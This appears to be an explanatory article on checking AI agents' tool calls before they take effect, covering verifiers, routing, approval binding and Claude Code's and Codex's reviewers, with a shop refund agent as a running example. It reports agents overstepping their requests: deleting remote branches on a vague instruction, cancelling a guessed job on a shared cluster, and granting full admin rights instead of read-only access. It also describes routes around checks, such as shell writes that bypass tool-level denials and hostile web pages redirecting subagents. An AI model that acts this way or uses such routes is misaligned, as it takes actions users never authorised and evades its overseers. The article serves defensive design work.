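# Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect: verifiers, conditions and verdicts

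## What it means to check an agent's action before it takes effect

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It can run shell commands, edit files, move money or send messages, and it receives the result of each step before choosing the next. Checking an agent's action before it takes effect means holding each operation the model requests until a separate process decides whether it may run. Engineers also call this runtime enforcement, tool-call mediation or, more loosely, a guardrail. The separate process can be a few lines of code, a second language model or a person who approves or rejects the operation.

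Checking an action before it takes effect matters because many effects are hard to reverse. A sent message cannot be taken back, and a shop that pays a refund by mistake has to ask the customer to return the money. How much protection the check gives depends on which operations reach it, which conditions it tests, how good its evidence is and what happens when its result is inconclusive.

### The gap between proposal and effect

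A language model on its own produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into action. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. When the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and one turn of conversation can contain hundreds of tool calls.

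*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness, the software around the model. It distinguishes a proposed action from an executed one. The model proposes an action by emitting structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Nothing outside the agent changes until the harness dispatches the call, and the harness can reject or repair the call first. Every agent of this design therefore has a gap between proposal and effect, whether or not anyone has put a check there.

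Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give a formal account of what a check in the gap does. Let $s_k$ be the state of the world at step $k$, as far as the rules are concerned with it, and let $t_k$ be the tool call that the agent proposes. A function $\Delta$ gives the state that the call would produce, and a policy $\Pi$ assigns Allow or Block to every state. The monitor suspends the call and computes

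$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k).$$

If $\Pi(s'_{k+1})$ is Block, the monitor discards the projected state, so that $s_{k+1} = s_k$, and returns feedback the agent can use to try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this the intercept-evaluate-commit cycle. Because the monitor applies $\Pi$ to a predicted state, it checks the wrong state if $\Delta$ is wrong about what the call will do, even if $\Pi$ is perfect.

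### A refund agent and its four rules

Suppose that an online shop runs an agent to answer its customers. The agent has three tools, with which it can look up orders, issue refunds and send messages. The shop sets four rules:

- R1: verify the customer's identity before any refund.
- R2: a refund above $200 needs a person's approval.
- R3: at most one refund per order.
- R4: tell the customer after each refund.

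A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up order 5512, finds a price of $80 and requests a refund of that amount. This refund is a *proposed action*, meaning an operation, with all its parameters, that the agent has requested but that has not yet run. Because the parameters are part of the action, an $800 refund on the same order would be a different proposed action and may deserve a different answer.

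The *verifier* is the process, separate from the agent, that tests the proposed action. A language model in this role is called a *reviewer model*. The *enforcement point* is the place in the software that holds the action until the verifier returns an answer, then carries out that answer. Without an enforcement point, the verifier's answer is only advice. Designers often give the two jobs to separate components. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which a policy engine evaluates the rules, while the instrumentation around the agent either releases the action to the tool or blocks it.

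The verifier tests a *condition*, which is a statement about the action, the state of the world or the history. R2 mostly concerns the action, because the amount is one of the action's parameters. R3 concerns the history, usually called the *trace*, which is the sequence of actions and events so far. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts existing tools partly by this distinction. Call checks examine a proposed call and its arguments, while history-based checks keep a record of earlier calls and test relations across them.

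The verifier's answer is its *verdict*, which is one of allow, deny, ask (refer the action to someone else) or abstain (no judgement). For a $250 refund under R2, the right verdict is ask. If the verifier gives no usable answer, perhaps because it has crashed, the enforcement point must still handle the action it is holding. A system that refuses the action in this case *fails closed*, and one that lets it through *fails open*.

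For the $80 refund the check runs as follows.

| Rule | Condition tested | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The owner of order 5512 has passed an identity check in this conversation | An entry in the trace from the shop's login service | Holds |
| R2 | The amount is at most $200, or a person has approved it | The amount in the proposed action | Holds |
| R3 | Order 5512 has no earlier refund | The payment ledger | Holds |
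| R4 | None yet | None yet | A duty to notify will begin with the refund |

The verdict is allow. The enforcement point passes the call to the payment service, which pays the refund, and the trace gains an entry for it. R4 requires a message after the refund, so the message cannot be a condition for releasing the refund. The verifier can only record that the agent must now send the customer a message. Rules like this need a notation for order and time, which temporal logic supplies. Suppose the payment service's reply is then lost and the agent, having seen no confirmation, proposes the same refund again. The parameters are identical, but R3 now fails, so the verdict is deny.

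The evidence column matters as much as the rules. If the only evidence for R1 were the agent's statement that the customer had passed the identity check, the verifier would be checking only the agent's account of events. The example therefore takes its evidence for R1 from the login service.

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. It can let through an action that the shop should have stopped, or it can stop one that was fine:

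$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{bad actions let through}}{\text{all bad actions}}, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable actions stopped}}{\text{all acceptable actions}}.$$

The miss rate is the share of bad actions that the verifier allows, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. If 20 of 1,000 proposed refunds are bad and the verifier allows 3 of them, its miss rate is 15%. If it also stops 49 of the 980 acceptable refunds, its false-block rate is 5%. When the verdict depends on whether a score passes a cut-off, moving the cut-off usually lowers one rate and raises the other. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, and neither does the miss rate alone, which is zero for a verifier that denies everything.

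### Sandboxes, alarms and self-critique

A sandbox limits what an agent can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, distinguishes sandboxing from approval. The sandbox sets technical boundaries, such as which files the agent can modify and whether its commands can use the network, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. In Codex's default mode for local work, the agent edits files in its workspace and runs routine commands there without asking, and the sandbox allows bad edits there as well as good ones. Likewise, a sandbox could restrict the shop's agent to the few servers it needs, but it would allow both the correct refund and the duplicate because both go to the payment service.

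*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that confining execution in a sandbox can cover routes that a check inside the agent framework misses. Sandboxes also complement checks on calls, because a person who has approved a sandbox's boundary need not approve every harmless command within it.

Monitoring uses many of the same techniques as a check, but after the action has taken effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and evaluates each one before the kernel executes it. A denied operation therefore never takes effect, unlike in designs that observe events and then react. Monitoring afterward can use the outcome as evidence, and it is the only way to find out whether the agent kept to R4. But if an alarm comes after the refund is paid, someone has to try to recover the money.

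Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a design for agents with built-in verification, observe that writers on agents use the word "verification" for everything from self-critique to formal proof, and they set conditions for it. The verdict must come from a component distinct from the one that produced what is being checked. This component may be ordinary program logic, a model call with restricted input or, preferably, a separate model. Self-critique, in which the model reviews its own proposal, fails this condition. The verdict must also be binding, so that a controller enforces it and the producer cannot treat it as advice. Two further conditions concern where a check sits in their architecture and how many retries it permits.

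Afoud and Wu found a loophole in that definition in their own pilot. Their judges were fresh calls to the same model they were reviewing, with the same settings and tool outputs, so they counted as external but shared that model's blind spots. Deterministic tests produced eight of the pilot's nine corrections. The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions with one small model, and Afoud and Wu decline to draw statistical conclusions from it, so it illustrates the argument for separateness more than it tests it. How separate a reviewer model has to be remains an empirical question.

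### Reference monitors and runtime verification

The idea of a mandatory check by a separate mechanism is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers that had to be shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Anderson's panel proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorized types of reference. The list can be a matrix with users and programs as rows, the resources they might request as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells.

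The report sets three requirements for the mechanism that does this: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson showed how a real machine, the HIS 635, failed them. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but to read or write data the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that protection suspended. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it fails the third requirement, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

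The same requirements still distinguish good designs from bad ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply them to coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and conclude that rules written in the prompt satisfy none of the three. If the shop only instructs its agent never to refund more than $200 without approval, a customer's message can lead the model to break the rule, and no separate mechanism checks the refund against the rule before the money moves. Li and colleagues also ran experiments on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks covered individual tools when they needed to cover the whole process. A file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell, so the system failed the requirement that the check always run.

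A reviewer model is hard to reconcile with the third requirement, since nobody can test a large language model completely. Anyone who uses one as a verifier gives up part of Anderson's standard to get judgements that a fixed list cannot make.

The other ancestor is *runtime verification*, a branch of computer science named after a 2001 workshop. Researchers at NASA did early work in the field on software for spacecraft and aircraft. Practitioners derive a monitor from a formal specification and feed it events from a running program, and the monitor gives a verdict on that run. Model checking and theorem proving are meant to establish conclusions about every possible run of the program. Runtime verification takes far less work than either and checks the actual system, but it covers only the behaviour that occurs. Afoud and Wu place their checks in this tradition and claim no formal guarantee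 beyond the single execution.

### What "allowed" means

The verdict on the $80 refund means that the tested conditions held on the evidence the verifier had, not that the refund was right. The kettle may have arrived in perfect order, since none of the four rules covers its condition. Or the person in the conversation may have stolen the customer's password, in which case the login service has recorded the thief as the customer. Anderson explicitly excluded this second problem from the reference monitor concept, which assumes that something else has identified every user correctly, that communications are protected and that the hardware works.

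Conditions can miss even very simple errors. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, one run returned a placeholder, an ellipsis in brackets, instead of an answer, and it passed all seven deterministic tests of the answer. A judge model caught it, and three lines of code were then enough to add an eighth test for it. A more troublesome case was a question that required four steps. The agent named the wrong person at the second step and built the rest on that error. Each intermediate answer still passed every test that applied to it, because it was non-empty, of the expected type and present in a retrieved text. The tests examined each step separately, so they missed the fault in how the steps fitted together.

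Evidence can mislead a verifier even when its conditions are sound. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent about to send material from two earlier messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates the probability that each message is sensitive, at 0.45 for one and 0.25 for the other. If the cut-off for each message is 0.50, the verifier treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the probability that at least one is sensitive is about 0.59 if they are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. The researchers instead compute an upper bound on the risk of the whole action and compare it with a single threshold. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the true risk cannot exceed this bound, so the calculation itself never causes the verifier to allow an action whose risk is above the threshold. But the verifier will still allow a message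 full of trade secrets to be sent if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.05.

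## Placing the check between proposal and execution

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and checking them all would be slow and expensive, so designers usually send only some proposed actions to the verifier. They also have to ensure that the action that runs is the one the verifier allowed. A mistake in either step can let a bad action through even if every verdict is correct.

### Which actions reach the verifier

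Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without review. So do actions that match an "always allow" rule in the user's settings.
2. File edits inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
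3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, adds exceptions to this order. For example, a write to certain protected paths goes to the classifier even when an allow rule matches it, and some external tools always prompt the user directly.

Codex's agent does routine work inside a sandbox without review. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, it requests approval. If the user has turned on the feature that OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. Blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted directories and shell commands that need wider permissions trigger a review. If the reviewer approves, the action runs, but the sandbox's limits stay the same. If it denies the request, the main agent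 receives the reasons and must find a safer method or ask the user.

| Proposed action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs |
| Edit an ordinary project file | Runs | Runs |
| Run the project's tests | Goes to the classifier, unless a narrow allow rule covers the command | Runs inside the sandbox |
| Edit a file outside the project | Goes to the classifier | Goes to the reviewer |
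| Contact an unfamiliar website | Goes to the classifier | Sandbox blocks it; the request to proceed goes to the reviewer |

The designs differ most on local commands such as the test run. Claude Code relies on the classifier to recognise a dangerous command, while Codex relies on the sandbox to limit what the command can damage. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox for shell commands, so a user can combine the two approaches.

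*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The proportions vary with the task and the sandbox's settings. The snapshot is a better measure of interruptions than of safety, because it doesn't include how many of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 unreviewed ones were bad.

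### Actions that bypass the verifier

If a bad action never reaches the verifier, the verifier cannot stop it. On such actions the miss rate is therefore 100%, however good the verifier is. Let $r$ be the share of bad actions that the routing sends to the verifier, and let $m$ be the verifier's miss rate on those. The miss rate of the check as a whole is

$$(1-r) + rm.$$

Suppose 20 proposed actions are bad and 5 of them take a route without review, so that $r = 0.75$. If the verifier misses 10% of the bad actions it receives, the check as a whole misses $0.25 + 0.075$, or 32.5%. With a perfect verifier, the check would still miss 25%.

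The unreviewed route also has a false-block rate of zero, which is much of its appeal. Whether skipping review is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unreviewed action can do. Codex's sandbox keeps that harm small for many commands, partly by denying them network access by default. But Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees.

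The shop should send every refund and message from its refund agent to the verifier and exempt only order lookups, which change nothing. R2, the only rule that requires a person, applies to refunds above $200. If the shop sent only those refunds to the verifier, the duplicate $80 refund would go straight to the payment service without being checked against R3.

Users can undo careful routing with a single broad rule. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows whatever a Python program can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Claude Code ignores these broad rules in auto mode because they would let commands skip the classifier,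 but it keeps narrow ones such as a rule for `npm test`. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Narrow rules are less of a problem. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes rules that let engineers view a pull request or read a cluster's logs outside the sandbox without approval.

Routing can also depend on labels that the verifier's designer doesn't control. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a call to an external tool if the toolmaker has labeled the tool destructive. Without that label, a call to a destructive tool may reach the reviewer only if someone has configured approval for it separately.

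### What counts as one action

A shell command can chain several operations, and a script can contain hundreds, so a designer has to decide how much the verifier judges at once. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real effect more than by the command's wording. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, because the short command that starts it reveals almost nothing. If the classifier cannot work out an action's effect, it may block the action. By default, it blocks a recursive deletion if the target is a variable never defined in the conversation, but allows the deletion once the agent writes out the actual path.

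Suppose the shop lets its agent run code, and the agent writes a script to refund 40 buyers of a faulty kettle $80 each. If the verifier checks the script as a single tool call, it has no refund amount to compare with R2's limit and no order number to look up for R3. If it checks the 40 refunds separately, it can test both rules, but each refund looks small and the $3,200 total is easy to overlook. A verifier for scripts needs to check both the individual operations and their combined effect.

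Designers also have to choose when to inspect the code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the agent's generated code and pauses before running it if it calls a sensitive tool. This stops the script before any refund goes out, but the refund amounts may not exist yet if the script calculates them as it runs. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes another option, which is to ask for approval when the code is about to make an individual tool call. The amounts are known by then, but earlier parts of the script may already have taken effect. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs and does not review the tool calls inside it. The user's deny and ask rules still apply to those calls, but they match commands as written and can miss a command written in an unexpected form.

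### Work delegated to another agent

An agent can hand part of its task to a *subagent*, a second agent that works separately and reports back. This makes it harder to tell what the user authorised, because the main agent's instruction appears in the subagent where the user's message would be, and even a task the main agent invented looks like a user request. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the hand-off, while the user's original messages are still available for comparison. If the classifier denies the hand-off, the subagent doesn't start. Once the subagent is working, each of its actions goes through the same routing as the main agent's.

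The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes. A subagent that started with an acceptable task may have since read a web page containing hostile instructions, so the classifier reviews its actions and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier finds a problem, it still delivers the report but attaches a warning. The warning can't undo what the subagent has already done, and it affects the main agent's next actions only if the main agent heeds it, whereas a denial at the hand-off is binding.

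### Tying an approval to one request

Suppose that during the refund agent's first weeks, an employee must approve every refund. The agent proposes $80 for order 5512, and the employee approves. Before the payment runs, the amount changes to $180, perhaps through a software fault or because the agent revised the request after another message from the customer. If the enforcement point has recorded only that "the refund for order 5512" was approved, it will pay $180.

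Testing the shop's rules again wouldn't catch the change, because the customer has still passed the identity check, $180 is below R2's limit and the order has no earlier refund. But the employee agreed to a different payment. The safeguard is to *bind* the approval to the request's exact parameters, so that a material change voids it.

One way to do this is with a hash, a short string that a program computes from the whole request. Changing $80 to $180 produces a different hash. The enforcement point stores the hash when the employee approves and computes it again from the request about to run. Here the hashes don't match, so the $180 refund goes back to the employee as a new proposal. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires such a hash before a high-risk request can run automatically and defines a specific denial code for a mismatch.

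*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another method, in which the system saves the complete request, waits for approval and then executes the saved copy. The agent can do other work in the meantime, but it cannot change the saved copy. In the shop's case, the payment service would pay the approved $80, and the agent would have to propose any further amount separately.

Payment law has long had a similar requirement for people. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a European regulation, the code that authenticates a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates it. An agent's actions are more varied than payments, so designers have to decide which parameters matter. In the opinion piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky proposes requiring a new decision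 if a purchase's supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially. If the fingerprint also covered the wording of an internal note, correcting a typo would void the approval, but leaving out the payee would let the money go to someone else.

Coding agents vary in how closely they tie an approval to a specific action. OpenAI's Codex lets a user overrule the reviewer's denial, but only for one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer still checks. In Claude Code, if other software changes an action's input after the classifier's review, the enforcement point can deny the action. OpenAI also lets users approve a type of action for a whole session, which reduces interruptions but means nobody checks the parameters of later actions.

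### Time of check and time of use

Even if the request stays the same, the facts behind the verdict can change before the action runs. Another employee might refund order 5512 by hand while the agent's request is waiting. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault, because the system acts on a fact that was true at the check but has since become false.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such openings in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel and office tools. They labelled the tasks by hand and found that 56 contained a step in which the agent reads something and a later step that assumes it hasn't changed. This count measures how common the opportunity is, not how often anything goes wrong in practice. They then fused pairs of tool calls so that the read and the action ran as one operation, which cut the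 average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers devoted to the problem, *Mind the Gap* and a study of ten open-source browser agents. That study found the same fault to be common in those agents, since a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

Combining the check and the execution into one step does not help when a person has to decide after the check and before execution. Cloudflare's sample code for an expense claim, for example, waits up to seven days for an approver. The conditions should then be tested again immediately before execution. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) specifies running the whole decision procedure again with current facts after any later approval. This leaves only a brief gap between the re-check and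 execution, which the shop could close by having its payment ledger reject a second refund for the same order when recording it.

An approval also needs a time limit, because the conditions never cover every fact that mattered to the person who gave it. For example, the customer may since have written back that the kettle works after all. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute permission is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. A short limit means approvals must be renewed more often, so a sensible length depends on how quickly the relevant facts change and how much harm a stale approval could do.

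Let $a$ be the approved request, $a'$ the request about to run and $H$ the fingerprint function. If the approval expires at time $T$, the enforcement point should release $a'$ at time $t'$ only if

$$H(a') = H(a), \quad t' \le T, \quad C(a', s') \text{ holds}, \quad \text{and the approval is unused},$$

where $C$ stands for the conditions and $s'$ for the current state of the world. For the $80 refund, each requirement catches a different problem:

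| What happens after approval | Requirement that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount becomes $180 | Matching fingerprint | New decision needed |
| Another employee refunds the order | Conditions (R3) | Deny |
| The request sits in a queue past its deadline | Time limit | New decision needed |
| The agent retries before the ledger has recorded the first payment | Unused approval | No second payment |

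*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines these requirements in a system called EffectMatch. The system binds an approval to the current state of the task, an expiry time and a single execution, among other things. If the shop in the paper's example approves paying an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer applies. EffectMatch marks an approval as used before the action's first effect, so a crash cannot make it available again. However, if a crash prevents the action from taking place, someone may have to approve it again.

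EffectMatch also checks the result, because an unchanged request can do more than anyone approved. In another example, an application approves changing an invoice's status to "paid", but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification. EffectMatch runs the update inside a transaction that it can still cancel, compares all the changes with the approved one and reverses everything when it finds the extra notification. On 12 business tasks, Zhang and colleagues introduced faults in 39 combinations and ran each three times. EffectMatch rejected every faulty result and accepted every clean one. However, the researchers chose the faults themselves. The method also needs a database configuration in which EffectMatch can observe or block every route to a lasting change, and EffectMatch must be able to cancel the action after seeing its result. It can't do that with a refund sent to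 an outside payment service, so the shop has to complete its checks before sending the request.

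## Writing the conditions the verifier tests

A verifier tests only the conditions someone has written, and some are much harder to decide than others. A program can immediately check whether a refund amount is positive, but even a person who reads the whole conversation may be unsure whether the customer wanted a refund.

### Seven kinds of condition

Let $\text{refund}(o, x, d)$ be a proposed payment of $x$ dollars for order $o$ into account $d$. The table gives one condition of each kind for this action, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to decide.

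| Kind | Condition for the refund agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | $o$ is a four-digit order number and $x$ is a positive amount in whole cents | The request itself |
| Current state | Order $o$ exists, and the customer paid at least $x$ for it | The order database |
| Authority | This agent may issue refunds, and $x \le 200$ or an employee has approved the refund | The agent's permissions and the approval record |
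| History and running totals | Order $o$ has no earlier refund, and today's refunds plus $x$ come to at most $2,000 | The payment ledger |
| Origin and flow of data | $d$ comes from the record of the original payment, not from a message | A record of where each value came from |
| Predicted effect | The refund will change the customer's balance and the ledger, and nothing else | A model of the payment service, or a trial run |
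| User intent | The customer asked for a refund of order $o$ | The customer's messages |

If a condition depends on current state, the designer has to arrange a lookup of that state. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes such a lookup for the version-control system git. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any.

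When an agent is about to grant access, the condition has to compare that access with what the task requires, as well as test whether the agent is allowed to assign roles. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A condition that tested only whether the agent could assign roles would have allowed this.

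The table adds a $2,000 daily limit to the shop's four rules, which catches the script that pays 40 refunds of $80. R3 allows all 40 because each is for a different order. If the shop has paid no other refunds that day, the first 25 bring the total to exactly $2,000 and the 26th fails. Earlier actions can also be a reason to allow a new one. By default, Claude Code lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session.

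Conditions on data flow depend on what the data is, where it came from and where it is going. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. The classifier rules in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* allow confidential material in a private repository, but never secrets such as passwords. For the shop, the main danger is a customer's message that asks for the money to go to a new account. The account number may be valid, so the verifier's only reason to stop the payment is that the number came from the message.

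A command's effect can depend on facts that are missing from its text. The shell command `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in the directory that the variable `DIR` names, but if `DIR` is empty, the command deletes from the root of the file system. Claude Code therefore never lets an allow rule approve such a command. An action can also have a delayed effect, as when a change to an automated build script does nothing when the agent saves it but sends a password to an outside server on the next build. Claude Code's block rule applies when the change lands in the repository, whether or not a build follows.

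### What a request authorises

The customer with the cracked kettle never asked for a refund and may have wanted a replacement. None of the shop's four rules covers what the customer wanted, so the verifier allowed the refund.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent did more than the user intended. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist both locally, on the user's machine, and remotely, on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, used a pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete them.

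The deletion was related to the request and may have been what the user wanted, but the user hadn't mentioned the remote copies or said which branches counted as old, so the agent decided both itself. Anthropic would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent had guessed which job to cancel, and that job could have belonged to someone else.

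Anthropic's instructions to the classifier draw a general rule from such cases: whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. One way to write the rule as a condition is to let $P(a)$ be the set of consequential choices in action $a$, such as its operation, its target and how far it reaches, and $U$ the set of choices that the user's words settle. The request authorises the action only if

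$$P(a) \subseteq U.$$

For the branch deletion, $P(a)$ contains "the remote copies" but $U$ does not. If the user had asked the agent to delete three remote branches by name, $U$ would have covered every choice. Disputes about consent are then about which choices are consequential and how clearly the user must have specified them.

A coding agent's user can often authorise a risky action, because the work at risk is the user's own. But when the shop's customer sends a message asking for $800, the message is good evidence that the customer wants the money, but it doesn't authorise the agent to spend the shop's money. The shop therefore needs separate conditions for intent and authority.

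### Block rules, exceptions, then intent

Claude Code's classifier applies its written criteria in a fixed order:

1. A *hard-deny* rule blocks the action whatever the user has asked for. The built-in rule of this kind covers sending private data to outsiders.
2. A *soft-deny* rule blocks the action unless an exception or the user's intent clears it. One such rule covers the force push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch.
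3. An *allow* exception clears soft blocks in routine cases, such as installing packages that the project already lists.
4. *Explicit user intent* clears any remaining soft block, but only if the user's message directly and specifically describes the exact action.

If $D_h$ and $D_s$ stand for a match with a hard-deny or soft-deny rule, $E$ for an exception and $I$ for explicit intent, the order amounts to

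$$\text{block}(a) = D_h(a) \lor \big(D_s(a) \land \lnot E(a) \land \lnot I(a)\big).$$

Suppose the agent proposes a force push. If the user said "clean up the repo", $I$ is false and the classifier blocks the action. If the user said "force-push this branch", $I$ is true and the classifier allows it. If the agent proposes sending private code to an outside site, $D_h$ is true and the classifier blocks the action even if the user asked for it. The user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An action that matches no block rule needs no specific consent, so the protection depends heavily on how complete the list of rules is. Because the rules are written in prose and a model interprets them, the model can misjudge any term in the formula.

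Anthropic shipped more than twenty block rules in March 2026 and has since added many more. Several specify what the user must have named before the block clears:

| Proposed action | What the user must have named |
|---|---|
| Delete a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create in this session | The resource |
| Change where the repository sends its code | The new destination |
| Put content from a sensitive local file into a commit or a public post | The file and the destination |
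| Save a build-script change that will send secrets out when it runs | The effect of running it, not only the change |

Rules this specific are easier to apply than a general instruction to respect the user's wishes, because they define the consequential choices in advance.

The exceptions need as much care as the block rules, because a mistake in one can let a harmful action through. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison criticised the exception for installing packages from a project's own list. Such a list can name a package without fixing its version, so the agent may install a malicious new version if an attacker publishes one. Willison cited an attack that morning on LiteLLM, a widely used package. A package's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

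A user can also tighten the criteria by stating a limit in the conversation. If the user says "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions that it would otherwise allow. The block stays even if the agent concludes that the review has taken place. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code drops the message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings, which ordinary program code enforces before the classifier runs.

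### Strict and generous readings of consent

The argument for reading consent strictly is that wrongly allowing an action can do more harm than wrongly stopping it. If the verifier wrongly stops the deletion of some branches, the user has to write one more sentence. If it wrongly allows the deletion, colleagues may lose work. Verifiers also seem to find too much consent more often than too little. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but accepted evidence that fell short of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. A looser standard would probably lead to more of these misses.

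People delegate work to avoid spelling out every step, so a verifier that demands an exact description of each action gives much of that work back to them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the resulting friction is a security risk, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no checks or approve commands they don't understand. Codex's reviewer approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. Anthropic tried a classifier that received the agent's tool calls without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This result supports taking the user's words into account, but it doesn't show how loosely a verifier should interpret them.

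The two companies' written criteria are more similar than these arguments suggest. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user's authorisation is strong enough, so riskier actions need stronger authorisation. OpenAI also lets a policy specify classes of denial that the user cannot override, much like a hard-deny rule. Both companies therefore allow many risky actions, but not all, when the user explicitly requests them.

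Vague requests are the difficult cases. A generous reading is reasonable when the user can easily undo the result and nobody else depends on it. A strict reading is better for remote branches, where neither condition is assured. It also matters whether anyone is available to answer a question. The shop's agent can easily ask the customer "Would you like a refund or a new kettle?", but a coding agent that stops to ask at midnight may lose a night's work.

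### Where conditions come from

Many conditions start as organisational policy. A conceptual design from the software company Oracle gives typical examples for cloud computing: nobody may delete production resources without an approved change request, and some irreversible operations need a person's approval. The shop's R2 is a similar rule. The user's request adds conditions for a single task, such as a spending limit or an instruction to leave certain files alone. Law adds conditions that neither the organisation nor the user can waive, such as the European rule that ties a payment's authentication code to its amount and payee. Vendors also supply conditions through default rules, which most users of a product such as Claude Code start with.

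When these sources conflict, the result depends on who can override whom. In Claude Code, an administrator can add soft-deny rules for the whole organisation, and a developer can add personal exceptions. The classifier combines the two lists, so a developer's exception can override the organisation's rule. Anthropic warns that this combination is not a hard policy boundary. A company that wants a rule to hold regardless of developers' exceptions should use a deny rule in its managed settings. A custom list of hard-deny rules replaces the built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders unless it contains the keyword that includes the defaults.

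Conditions, like data, need to come from a trustworthy source. The classifier ignores rules in settings files stored in a project, because otherwise anyone who could change those files could add their own exceptions. But it does read the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which contains instructions for the agent, so text in the project can still influence its decisions.

### RefineAct and the mistranslated rule

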